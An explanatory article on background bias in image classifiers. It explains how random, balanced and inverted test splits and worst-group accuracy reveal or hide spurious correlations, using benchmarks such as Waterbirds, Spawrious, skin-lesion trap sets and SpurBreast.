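# Designing training, validation and test splits to measure and remove background bias in image classifiers

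## Background bias and why a random split hides it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". Developers train it by adjusting a neural network's parameters until its outputs match the labels on a collection of photographs. Because most things appear in the same few kinds of places, the network can get many labels right from the scenery. Background bias is this use of the scene behind an object to predict the object's label. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, illustrated it with a commercial image-tagging service. The service labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow at the seaside included water, beach and seashore and no animal.

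Before training, developers divide their images into three sets. They use the training set to fit the model's parameters. They use the validation set to compare trained versions of the model and choose settings that training does not fit, such as the learning rate or the stopping point. They keep the test set back until the end, to estimate how often the chosen model will be right about new images. Developers usually split the images at random. As *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains, a random split makes the test images a sample from the same distribution as the training images, so the test score measures performance on similar but unseen data.

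Random splitting does not remove a correlation that runs through the whole dataset. *SpurBreast* (Won et al., 2025), a study of breast MRI scans, describes random splitting as a way to prevent spurious correlations from arising. This is true of correlations that the split itself would introduce, for example by putting most patients from one hospital on the same side.

### Cows, camels and four groups

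Suppose a developer has 500 photographs of cows, 475 on grass and 25 on sand, and 500 of camels, 475 on sand and 25 on grass. The numbers are invented, but the animals come from a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), in which a network learns to classify green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

The type of ground is a spurious attribute here, meaning a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. A group is all the images that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so this collection has four groups. A group label is an annotation of which group an image belongs to. Cows on sand and camels on grass are the minority groups, where the animal appears on its less common background. The correlation strength is the share of a class's training images that show its usual background,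 which is 95% for both animals.

Links like this one arise because, for example, cows graze on grass and photographers choose what to shoot and where. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports that in CIFAR-100, a widely used benchmark of small photographs, camels appear in deserts more often than kangaroos do.

### Why training settles on the background

Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss over the n training images as small as possible:

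θ̂ = arg min over θ of (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, and ℓ a penalty that grows as the model's output departs from the label. The formula has no term for the background. If the developer trains on 600 of the 1,000 photographs, the rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" is right for roughly 570 of them, and every step towards that rule lowers the loss. Whether the network learns the rule depends on what it can learn most easily, and a patch of green is easier to learn than the shape of a cow. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say in their survey, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, that a model under standard training will favour the spurious attribute when that attribute is strongly correlated with the label and easier to learn than the object.

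Geirhos and colleagues show the same problem in a toy example. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons in images where each shape appeared only in certain corners. Rules based on shape, the number of white pixels or location fit those images equally well. The network learned to use location, so its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in different places.

A large network can memorise the 30 or so exceptions in the training set, so they may not force it to look at the animal. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained standard networks on three datasets until accuracy on the training examples reached at least 99.9% even in the worst group. On one of these, a collection of celebrity faces called CelebA, the label was hair colour and the spurious attribute was gender. The network's accuracy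 on the test images averaged 94.8% but was only 41.1% in the worst group. Checking each group's accuracy on the training images would not have revealed this gap.

*Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a version with real photographs, in which a network was trained on cows on grass and birds on water at a correlation strength of 0.9. On test images with the pairing flipped, its accuracy was 59.9%. A network that used only the background would have scored about zero on those images, and one that used only the animal would have lost no accuracy, so this network used both.

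### The argument against the random split

Suppose the developer tests two classifiers on 200 photographs picked at random from the 1,000. One is the background rule, and the other ignores the ground and recognises the animal correctly 95% of the time, wherever it stands.

| Group | Expected test images | Accuracy of the background rule | Expected accuracy of the animal recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
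| Cows on grass | 95 | 100% | 95% |
| Camels on sand | 95 | 100% | 95% |
| Cows on sand | 5 | 0% | 95% |
| Camels on grass | 5 | 0% | 95% |
| All images | 200 | 95% | 95% |

Both classifiers in the table score 95%, but only one can recognise a cow. A random split copies the correlation between label and background from the training set into the test set, and average accuracy weights each group by how often it occurs. When both are true, a classifier can fail completely on the minority groups and lose only five points, so nobody can tell the two classifiers apart from their scores.

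A small test set drawn at random matches the background bias of the full collection only approximately. In a test set of 200 images, the share on the usual background will mostly fall between 92% and 98%. This scatter shrinks as the collection grows, so more data of the same kind makes the match closer but doesn't make the test any better at revealing the bias. A random split can also copy links that nobody had in mind into the test set. *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session* (2026) describes a classifier that received only sensor readings. On a random split, its macro-F1, an accuracy-like score averaged over the classes, was 0.885. It fell to 0.653 when each series of images was kept entirely on one side of the split, so much of the first score came from recognising series that were also in the training set.

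Copying the bias into the test set is also a choice. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that data are not naturally shuffled; researchers shuffle them. In their version of the example, cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. That difference is evidence that the link between cows and pasture is unstable, and pooling and shuffling the pictures removes it.

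The premise about weighting is plain arithmetic. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, write average accuracy as

average accuracy = Σ over groups g of (share of g in the training data) × (accuracy within g)

which for the background rule gives 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 0% = 95%. On SpuCoSun, a dataset they built with four classes and 16 groups, standard training averaged 96.0% while accuracy in the worst group was 29.3%. Reporting accuracy class by class would not help with the cows and camels either. The background rule is right about 95% of the cows and 95% of the camels, and so is the recogniser.

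The tie in the table is exact because the example sets the recogniser's accuracy at 95%, the same as the correlation strength. A rule that uses only the background cannot be expected to beat the correlation strength on a random split, so a score of 98% on a large test set would show that the classifier uses something besides the background, but not that it ignores the background. A model that is always right on the usual backgrounds and right 60% of the time on the unusual ones scores 98%, and so does a model that is right 98% of the time on both.

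### What per-group scores would need

The table itself suggests a way out, which is to report its rows. The usual single-number summary is worst-group accuracy:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (images in g classified correctly) / (all images in g)

It is 0% for the background rule and 95% for the recogniser on the same random split. The split therefore still contains the information, but the average hides it, and recovering it takes two things that developers often lack.

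Measuring a classifier's accuracy on each group requires group labels for the test images, and evaluators must first know which attribute to label. Background is an obvious choice when cows usually appear on grass and camels on sand, but the right attribute may be harder to identify in other datasets. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes the more common situation, in which the people checking a finished model have a held-out set with the same correlation as the training data and rarely have group labels.

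They also need enough minority images. Five camels on grass are enough to distinguish a classifier with 0% accuracy from one with 95%, but real classifiers are seldom at those extremes. Even the recogniser, with a true accuracy of 95% everywhere, has a 40% chance of at least one mistake among ten minority images, and one mistake in a group of five lowers its measured worst-group accuracy to 80%. For a classifier whose true accuracy on camels on grass is 80%, an estimate from five images has a standard error of 18 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points takes 64 such images. They make up 2.5% of the collection, so a random test set would need about 2,560 photographs to include that many.

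Real minority groups can be rarer still. In CelebA, blond men are 1,387 of 162,770 training images, so a random 1,000 would contain eight or nine. MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, also has rare groups. To measure them accurately, Sagawa and colleagues put half of the examples in the validation and test sets, compared with about a tenth in the standard split. For Waterbirds, their dataset of birds pasted onto chosen backgrounds, they could make as many minority test images as they needed. The need for enough minority images is one practical reason to use balanced test sets, in which every background is equally common within each class, and inverted ones, which reverse the training set's pairing of class and background.

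### Class imbalance is a different problem

Background bias is sometimes confused with class imbalance, which lets a classifier score well by always predicting the more common label. Suppose a dataset has 900 cows and 100 camels, with half of each on grass and half on sand. Predicting "cow" every time scores 90%, even though the background carries no information about the animal. In the original collection, the background carries a lot of information about the animal, but the classes are exactly equal in size, so the usual remedy for imbalance, collecting more images of the rarer animal, does not apply.

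Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separate the two formally. They treat an image x as made of core features, which represent the label, and attributes a such as the background, and they factor the probability of a label y as

P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y)

Class imbalance affects the last factor, the frequency of the label, while a spurious correlation affects the middle one. If a model has not yet learned anything about the animals themselves, the middle factor reduces to P(a | y) / P(a). With 500 cows and 500 camels, it is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 for a cow on grass and 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 for a cow on sand, while the last factor is 0.5 for either animal. With 900 cows and 100 camels, each split evenly between grass and sand, the middle factor is 1 and the last is 0.9 for cows and 0.1 for camels. A dataset can have both problems. Yang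 and colleagues list CelebA under both, and MetaShift, a cats-and-dogs dataset, under spurious correlation only.

### When context is worth using

Background bias is hard to distinguish from sensible use of context. Geirhos and colleagues note that humans also react faster to objects in expected surroundings, though their judgements suffer much less than a network's when the surroundings are missing. If an animal is a brown smudge on the horizon, the ground under it may be the best evidence available, and a classifier that ignored the ground would be needlessly less accurate.

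Which classifier is better depends on where it will be used. Let r be the share of images in use that show the usual background. The background rule then has accuracy r, and the recogniser has 95% whatever r is. On ranches where r is 99%, the background rule is more accurate on average. In a zoo where either animal is equally likely to stand on either ground, r is 50% and the rule is no better than chance. A random split tests both classifiers at r = 95%, because that is the share in the collection. If a developer knows that the images in use will resemble the collection, this is the right test of average accuracy, and most of the argument against it no longer applies. The remaining objection is that the background rule still mislabels every camel on grass, and in a medical or policing application the equivalent errors may affect the people who matter most.

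Arjovsky and colleagues define a correlation as spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. By this definition, a correlation can be useful without being causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and bright nights. The phase of the moon drives both, so a model could predict the tide fairly well from the light even though neither causes the other.

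Bell and Wang read 287 papers on the subject and found that only 12 defined spuriousness causally. The most common objection to a correlation, made in 126 papers, was that it would fail to generalise, but the researchers rarely specified which images or settings a model should generalise to. Anyone who calls a classifier's use of grass a bias without stating something about r is guessing about the conditions in which the classifier will be used. Splitting the images differently cannot provide that information.

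## Building a training set with a known amount of bias

In a collection of ordinary photographs, how often cows appear on grass is uncontrolled, and measuring it requires labelling every background. Researchers who study background bias therefore often set the strength of the correlation between object and background themselves. They paste objects onto scenes, select real images so that certain labels and backgrounds occur together, or generate images from text. These methods differ in how strong a correlation they can produce and in what else changes with it.

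### Pasting objects onto chosen scenes

Waterbirds is a widely used example of pasting. Sagawa and colleagues built it from two existing collections. Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB) has photographs of birds, each with its species and a mask that marks which pixels belong to the bird. Places has photographs of scenes. The construction runs as follows:

1. Label each bird by species. Seabirds such as gulls and puffins count as waterbirds, as do waterfowl such as mallards and grebes. All other species are landbirds.
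2. Keep CUB's official division into training and test photographs, and move a random 20% of the training photographs into a validation set.
3. Cut each bird out along its mask.
4. Paste it onto a scene from Places. Water scenes show an ocean or a natural lake, and land scenes show a bamboo or broadleaf forest.
5. In the training set, give 95% of waterbirds a water scene and 95% of landbirds a land scene. In the validation and test sets, split each class equally between water and land, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure.

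Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, give the resulting counts:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| All images | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

A rule that used only the background would correctly classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) and about half of the test images. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common image network, until it classified every training image correctly. Its test accuracy was 97.3% when they weighted each group by its share of the training set, but 60.0% in the group with the lowest accuracy.

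Pasting lets a researcher put any bird on any scene, and so set the correlation strength anywhere between 50% and 100% with the same birds. Luo and colleagues also point out that the spurious attribute in Waterbirds corresponds cleanly to the annotated groups, while CelebA and MetaShift contain more varied, naturally occurring correlations.

Pasting does not control every property of the dataset. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one in the Waterbirds training set, so it has a class imbalance as well as a background bias. Pasted images can also look wrong. Roder and Schweighofer (2026) acknowledge in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* that their pasting method does not check whether object and scene fit together, and can put objects in unrealistic places.

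The 95% figure also describes only the last stage of training. Sagawa and colleagues started from a network pretrained on other images, as most work on Waterbirds does, and those images can have their own background bias. Roder and Schweighofer tested CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned pictures, without training it on Waterbirds. It scored 60.0% overall and 31.5% in the worst group. The odd class names may explain part of these low scores, since few captions contain the word "landbird", but a network can do badly on the minority groups without having seen the 95% training set.

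### Choosing among real images

Medical researchers have less freedom to cut and paste, because licences and regulations often require them to leave the images unaltered (Won et al.). They can still decide which images go into each set.

Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, built a training set with a known amount of bias from photographs of skin lesions, which a classifier has to label malignant or benign. They annotated 3,466 images by hand for seven artefacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink markings and patches stuck to the skin. Some of these, such as hair, can lie on top of the lesion, so the bias doesn't come only from the background.

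In the original data, the artefacts correlated only modestly with the diagnosis. The researchers therefore built "trap sets", which strengthen the correlations and reverse their direction between training and test. For example, most malignant lesions with dark corners go into the training set, and most benign lesions with dark corners go into the test set. A network that learns to treat dark corners as a sign of cancer then does badly on the test set.

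The performance measure was AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random malignant image a higher score than a random benign one. Guessing gives 50%. On the trap test set, the Inception-v4 network scored 52.6% and the smaller ResNet-18 scored 44.7%. On images from a different collection, an atlas for training dermatologists, they scored 78.5% and 72.2%. So the networks had learned something useful about lesions, but artefacts that suggested the wrong diagnosis outweighed it. A debiasing method that trains the network to discard information about the artefacts raised ResNet-18's score on the trap test only to 51.4%.

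*Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2022) added a bias level from 0 to 1, which sets the probability that an image goes to the set chosen by the trap procedure instead of a random one. The split is random at level 0 and a full trap at level 1. The researchers applied this to a larger collection, with 12,360 training and 6,182 test images, and used classifiers to detect the artefacts. The table gives the correlation between malignancy and four of the seven artefacts, with the training value before the slash and the test value after it.

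| Artefact | Level 0 | Level 0.5 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.23 / −0.13 | 0.36 / −0.44 |
| Rulers | 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.25 / −0.07 | 0.35 / −0.34 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| Patches | −0.14 / −0.15 | −0.11 / −0.22 | −0.06 / −0.32 |

Level 0 is a random split, so it still contains bias. The trap reverses only five of the seven artefact correlations. The correlation for gel bubbles barely changes with the level, and patches are correlated with benign lesions in both the training and test sets, more strongly in the test set.

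None of the training correlations is very strong either. The largest is 0.36, whereas the same calculation on the Waterbirds training counts gives 0.87. Researchers can only select from existing images, and here a single split has to work for seven artefacts at once. Standard training nevertheless reached an AUC of only 0.58 on the level 1 test, possibly because a network can combine several weak cues, a possibility Bissoto, Valle and Avila had raised two years earlier. The best AUC, 0.74, came from using a training method that prioritises the groups the model classifies worst and replacing everything around the lesion in the test images with random noise.

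In SpurBreast, Won et al. trained a classifier to detect whether a single slice of a breast MRI scan contains a tumour. From a collection of scans of over 900 cancer patients, they first drew 150 patients at random for the test set. They then skewed the remaining data completely. For example, they took all tumour slices from patients scanned at a magnetic field strength of 1.5 tesla and all tumour-free slices from patients scanned at 3 tesla.

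This uses up data, because each patient can contribute only one kind of slice. In the field-strength version, 400 patients supply 9,562 training slices, compared with 19,252 from 400 patients without the skew. Won et al. tried more than 100 attributes and reported five of them. These are the accuracies of ResNet-50:

| Attribute that goes with the label | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None (400 patients) | 75% | 77% |
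| Type of surgery | 70% | 74% |
| Ethnicity | 85% | 72% |
| Menopause status | 85% | 71% |
| Field strength | 99% | 52% |
| Vertical flip | 100% | 52% |

Won et al. added the vertical flip by editing the images, while the other four attributes come from the patients' records. They repeated the field-strength and flip experiments ten times with different patients and got the same pattern each time.

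All five attributes predicted the label perfectly in training, but only two of them dominated the classifier's predictions. Correlation strength therefore measures how well an attribute would work as a shortcut in the training data. Whether a network uses the shortcut also depends on how easily it can detect the attribute, which people judge poorly. Won et al. say people cannot tell 1.5-tesla images from 3-tesla ones by eye.

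### Generating the images

Lynch and colleagues made Spawrious in 2023 using a text-to-image model, a program that produces an image from a written description. According to Roder and Schweighofer, it has four classes of dog (bulldog, dachshund, labrador and corgi) and six backgrounds (desert, jungle, dirt, snow, beach and mountain), which makes 24 possible groups. Someone who generates images can in principle fill any of these groups with as many pictures as they like, without needing masks or having to find photographs of rare combinations, such as a corgi in a desert.

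Spawrious pairs dogs and backgrounds in two ways:

- **One-to-one.** Each breed has its own usual background in 90% of its training images. The other 10% show a background that all four breeds share. In the test set the breeds change backgrounds, giving combinations that never occurred in training.
- **Many-to-many.** Two breeds share one pair of backgrounds in equal proportions, and the other two breeds share another pair. In the test set the two pairs of backgrounds swap places.

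In a many-to-many training set, bulldogs and dachshunds might appear in the desert and the jungle, while labradors and corgis appear in snow and on the beach. Snow then rules out a bulldog but doesn't help distinguish a labrador from a corgi. The network therefore has to learn how the breeds within each pair differ, but not how a bulldog differs from a corgi. If it used the scene to choose the pair and the dog to choose the breed within that pair, it would classify every training image correctly and every test image incorrectly.

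Each kind of pairing has an easy, a medium and a hard version. In Roder and Schweighofer's experiments, standard training reached these worst-group accuracies:

| Pairing | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 89.1% | 34.5% | 71.7% |
| Many-to-many | 81.1% | 50.7% | 51.3% |

The three one-to-one versions have the same nine-to-one ratio and differ only in which breeds go with which backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy still varies by more than 50 points, and the "medium" version is much harder than the "hard" one. The objects matter too. Roder and Schweighofer generated a many-to-many dataset with four types of vehicle (sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks) in four settings, and standard training reached only 9.5% accuracy in the worst group.

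Changing only the background is harder with generated images than with pasted ones. A bird in Waterbirds keeps the same pixels on any background, but when someone changes "desert" to "snow" in a description, the model draws a new dog, and its pose, size or coat may change with the scene. Generated pictures may also be unusually similar to the data used to pretrain models. CLIP's worst-group accuracy ranged from 79.6% to 92.4% on the six versions of Spawrious, compared with 31.5% on Waterbirds. Roder and Schweighofer attribute this to the many pictures of dogs in CLIP's pretraining data and to the weaker links between dogs and these backgrounds.

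### Correlation strength and the number of minority images

It is easy to treat "95% correlation" as a full description of how biased a training set is. It gives only the minority share. The number of minority images in a class also depends on the size of the class:

minority images = images in the class × (1 − correlation strength)

In Waterbirds, both classes have a correlation strength of 95%, which leaves 184 landbirds on water but only 56 waterbirds on land. CelebA's blond class has a similar correlation strength, since Luo and colleagues report that 6% of blond celebrities are men. However, it has 1,387 images of blond men, about 25 times the number of waterbirds on land.

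The share and the number affect training in different ways. The share determines how much mistakes on the minority group count in the average loss. The number affects how well the network's performance on those images carries over to new ones. Sagawa and colleagues approximate the gap between training loss and test loss in group g as

gap in group g ≈ C / √(number of training images in g)

where C is a constant that they tune. For Waterbirds this predicts a gap almost eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. In one of their models, which they trained to do well on the worst group, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. The formula is a rule of thumb, but it gets the direction right.

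Experiments that raise the correlation strength often also reduce the number of minority examples. If a researcher takes Waterbirds from 95% to 99% and keeps the number of waterbirds the same, the waterbirds on land drop from 56 to 11. A fall in worst-group accuracy could then come from the stronger correlation or from having only 11 examples. One way to check is to keep all 56 and add waterbirds on water until the correlation reaches 99%. That requires about 5,544 waterbirds on water instead of 1,057, so the training set grows. The formula above links class size, correlation strength and minority count, so changing one always changes at least one of the others. Separating their effects requires two series of experiments, each holding a different quantity fixed.

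### When the correlation is 100%

At a correlation strength of 100%, there are no minority images. If every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land, the rules "label the bird" and "label the scene" give the same answer for every image, so both have zero training error. It is then impossible to tell from the training data which rule is intended, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help.

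*Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2023) makes the same observation about its own design, which uses a coloured square as the spurious attribute. At a training bias of 100, the square and the object both predict the label fully. The network's choice between them then depends on which feature it learns more easily and on what it learned before.

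Roder and Schweighofer tested this by removing the 240 minority images from the Waterbirds training set, which is 5% of the total. These are the worst-group accuracies with and without them:

| Training method | With minority images | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Method of Chang and colleagues, which uses exact masks of the birds | 85.7% | 79.1% |

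Group DRO needs images from the minority groups, so it can't help when those groups are empty. The masks help because they show which part of the picture should matter, which the labels don't. Roder and Schweighofer's method needs only rough labels of foreground and background on 287 images. It uses them to learn to separate birds from scenes, then trains on new combinations of the two. It reached 92.2% without any minority images.

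Accuracy with standard training did not fall to zero, so the network must have used the bird to some extent, even though the training labels did not favor the bird over the background. It probably learned to do so from the images used in pretraining.

### How small a bias matters

Waterbirds, SpurBreast and the one-to-one version of Spawrious all have a correlation strength of 90% or more. Bissoto and colleagues (2023) list five common benchmarks, all with a training bias of at least 80%. To study weaker biases, they took nine pairs of classes from ImageNet and put a red or blue square at the edge of every training image. At a training bias of 70%, for example, 70% of the images in one class have a blue square and 30% have a red one, and the other class has the reverse. They tested eight bias levels between 52% and 80%, with 2,400 training images for each pair of classes and ten training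 runs per setting.

As the training bias rose, performance improved steadily on test images with the usual colours and fell steadily on images with the colours swapped. Even the lowest levels of bias had an effect. The fitted slopes had magnitudes of 1.17 for the usual colours and 1.22 for the swapped ones, but only 0.13 for images without squares and 0.14 for squares in new colours. The networks had therefore learned to recognise the objects about as well under a strong bias as under a weak one, but their predictions depended on the square whenever a familiar one was present.

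The researchers also tested the networks on kinds of object that were missing from training, which is like teaching a network to recognise flowers from roses and poppies, then testing it on tulips. The networks relied on the squares slightly less for these objects, with slopes of 0.98 and 1.10, although the researchers had expected them to rely on the squares more.

A coloured square is a much simpler cue than a forest, so these results may exaggerate the effect of a weak link between object and scenery. Bissoto and colleagues compared them with earlier trap-set results on real images and found a similar pattern between bias levels 0 and 0.5. But they also criticise trap sets for controlling the bias by moving images between training and test, which changes the test images whenever the bias level changes. If the score drops between levels 0 and 0.5, the network may be relying more on artefacts,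 or the new test set may simply contain harder lesions.

The objection is valid, and it applies to the only part of the study that used real spurious cues. Bissoto and colleagues accept the uncertainty as typical of real data and cite it as a reason for also using squares. SpurBreast avoids the problem because its test patients stay the same whichever attribute Won et al. skew, but it tests only a 100% correlation. Combining the two ideas, with a fixed test set and a training set skewed to various degrees, would give a cleaner measurement.

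### Three sets with three different minority shares

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) needed to control the bias of two training sets instead of the usual one. They studied a procedure in which a weaker model, the teacher, learns from a small labelled set and then labels a larger unlabelled set. A stronger model, the student, learns from the teacher's labels. The procedure succeeds if the student is more accurate than the teacher.

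The researchers divided the data into a labelled set for the teacher, an unlabelled set for the student and a test set, with minority shares a, b and t respectively. A random split would make the three shares about equal. The researchers set them separately so that they could trace an error to the data it came from. Liu and colleagues note that in practice the labelled set's share is usually fixed, but whoever collects the unlabelled images can control the minority share among them.

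In their mathematical model, which uses linear regression, the part of the teacher's error that comes from the spurious correlation is proportional to

(t − a)² × D

where D measures how far apart the majority and minority groups lie in the teacher's internal representation. If the student represents the groups in a way unrelated to the teacher's, the corresponding part of its error is proportional to

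(b − a)² × D

with the same constant in front. Take a teacher trained on 5% minority images and a balanced test set, so that a = 0.05 and t = 0.5. The teacher's term is 0.45² × D, or about 0.20 × D. If the unlabelled set also has 5% minority images, the student's term is zero. If the unlabelled set is balanced, the student's term is 0.20 × D, and the advantage over the teacher on this part of the error is gone.

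This is surprising because balancing a training set is the obvious remedy for background bias. A plausible explanation is that the labels come from a biased teacher. The teacher makes most of its mistakes on minority images, so adding more of these images gives the student more wrong labels.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with real classifiers, using the Waterbirds, BFFHQ and ImageNet-9 datasets and a new set of cat and dog images with indoor and outdoor scenes. A more balanced unlabelled set increased the student's gain when the teacher had learned from balanced data, but reduced it when the teacher had learned from data with the original bias. They trained only the final layer of each network, so the result may not carry over to training the whole network. The supply of minority images also limited how far they could vary the shares.

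## Test sets that break or reverse the link between background and label

Waterbirds has a skewed training set and a test set in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. A test set can also keep the training set's link between background and label, or reverse it. Suppose a test set has 100 cows and 100 camels, and the correlation strength in training was 95%. The table shows the three versions and the expected scores of the two classifiers from the earlier example: the rule "grass means cow, sand means camel", and the recogniser that is right 95% of the time on any ground.

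| Test set | Cows on grass / on sand | Camels on sand / on grass | Background rule | Animal recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 / 5 | 95 / 5 | 95% | 95% |
| Balanced | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50% | 95% |
| Inverted | 5 / 95 | 5 / 95 | 5% | 95% |

A random split produces an original test set, give or take sampling error. In a balanced test set, the ground carries no information about the animal, so the background rule does no better than chance. The rule's worst-group accuracy is 0% on all three sets because it gets every cow on sand wrong, whether there are 5 or 95. The mix of groups changes the average score and the precision of each group's score, but not the classifier's true accuracy within a group.

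Let r be the share of test images that show the usual background, u the accuracy on those images and m the accuracy on the rest. Then

accuracy = r × u + (1 − r) × m

Accuracy falls by 0.9 × (u − m) from the original set to the inverted one, which is 90 points for the background rule and zero for the recogniser. If all three sets draw on the same groups, accuracy on the balanced set is halfway between accuracy on the other two.

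Some researchers report u and m directly. In *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) call the two kinds of image bias-aligned and bias-conflicting. In the hardest experiment in *BiasEdit* (2026), the training set had no bias-conflicting images. The competing methods scored very high on aligned test images and often below random guessing on conflicting ones. A network that had learned nothing would score at chance, so a score below chance means the spurious attribute is causing wrong answers.

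Researchers who can't paste objects onto new scenes usually have to make balanced and inverted sets by discarding images. If 50 of 1,000 test photographs have the unusual background, they can make a balanced set of 100 or an inverted set of about 53.

### How precisely a test set measures a rare group

The standard error of a group's measured accuracy is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the true accuracy and n the number of test images in the group. Waterbirds has 642 test images of waterbirds on land. For a classifier that is right about 85% of them, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 642) = 0.014, or 1.4 points. The test set has 1,284 waterbirds altogether, so with the training set's skew only about 64 would be on land, and the standard error would be 4.5 points. A 95% confidence interval would then stretch almost nine points either side of the measured value, instead of less than three.

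For worst-group accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues report standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.9 points on Waterbirds and 2.3 to 3.7 points on CelebA, where they kept the official split. The CelebA figures imply a group of about 180 test images. These standard deviations cover only the variation due to the choice of test images. Retraining the same network from a different random start adds more variation.

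Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be lower than the true value, because the lowest of several noisy scores is likely to be one that came out low by chance. Suppose a classifier is right 85% of the time in each of four groups, so that its true worst-group accuracy is 85%. With 642 test images per group, the lowest of the four measured scores averages about 83.5%. With 64 images per group it averages about 80%, and with 16 groups of 64 images it averages about 77%. Whatever the true accuracies of the groups, the lowest measured score cannot on average exceed the lowest true accuracy.

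Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, also found that the measured gap between the best and worst groups overstated the true gap on average. They divided 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 equal groups and drew each group's score from a binomial distribution. The overstatement grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test data, did not solve the problem. In a simulation with 100 groups of 50 people, where the groups' true scores differed, the usual 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups contained the true value in only 15.4% of 1,000 runs. A correction for sampling noise raised this to 94.9%.

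This bias is small when one group's accuracy is far below the others', because that group then nearly always has the lowest measured accuracy. Standard training usually leaves such a group. The bias is largest when a debiasing method makes all the groups equally accurate, so worst-group accuracy somewhat understates how much the method helped. On Waterbirds, where the smallest test groups have 642 images each, the understatement is probably about one percentage point.

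### Recovering the ordinary average

A balanced test set doesn't directly measure how well a classifier would do on data like the training set. To calculate that, Sagawa and colleagues put the group accuracies from the balanced set into the earlier formula for average accuracy, weighting each by its group's share of the training set. Here is the calculation for Waterbirds, with invented accuracies.

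| Group | Share of training set | Share of test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 72.95% | 38.9% | 99% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.84% | 38.9% | 80% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.17% | 11.1% | 65% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.04% | 11.1% | 95% |

The reweighted average is 0.7295 × 99% + 0.0384 × 80% + 0.0117 × 65% + 0.2204 × 95% = 97.0%. The same predictions are correct for 87.4% of test images, and their worst-group accuracy is 65%.

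"Average accuracy on Waterbirds" can therefore mean two different things. For standard training, Sagawa and colleagues report a reweighted average of 97.3%. With the same 5% of minority images, Lee and colleagues report 73.2% on an unbiased test set. But Lee and colleagues also trained a smaller network from scratch, so the weighting explains only part of the difference.

SpuCo's *Overview*, the guide to a software library for experiments on spurious correlations, uses the same weights. It also gives a simpler reason for balancing: a randomly drawn test set may have no images from some groups.

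The reweighted average is useful for checking how much accuracy a debiasing method loses on data like the training set, but it is nearly useless for detecting bias. Raising the accuracy on waterbirds on land from 65% to 95% would increase the average by only 0.35 percentage points.

### A medical benchmark with three test sets

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested ten training methods on original, balanced and inverted test sets. None of their spurious attributes is literally a background, but the design would work in the same way for one. They used three datasets:

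- Morpho-MNIST has handwritten digits. The label is low (0–4) or high (5–9), and the spurious attribute is thin or thick strokes.
- CheXpert has chest X-rays. The label is fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), and the spurious attribute is the patient's sex.
- The third dataset has cross-sectional scans of the retina. The label is drusen, which are deposits under the retina, and the spurious attribute is an artificial filter that imitates noise from the scanner.

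The researchers selected training images so that the two classes were about equal in size and the correlation strength was 95%. They trained five models per method on different portions of the data and chose each model's stopping point by its validation loss. In the two medical datasets, they kept all of a patient's images in the same split.

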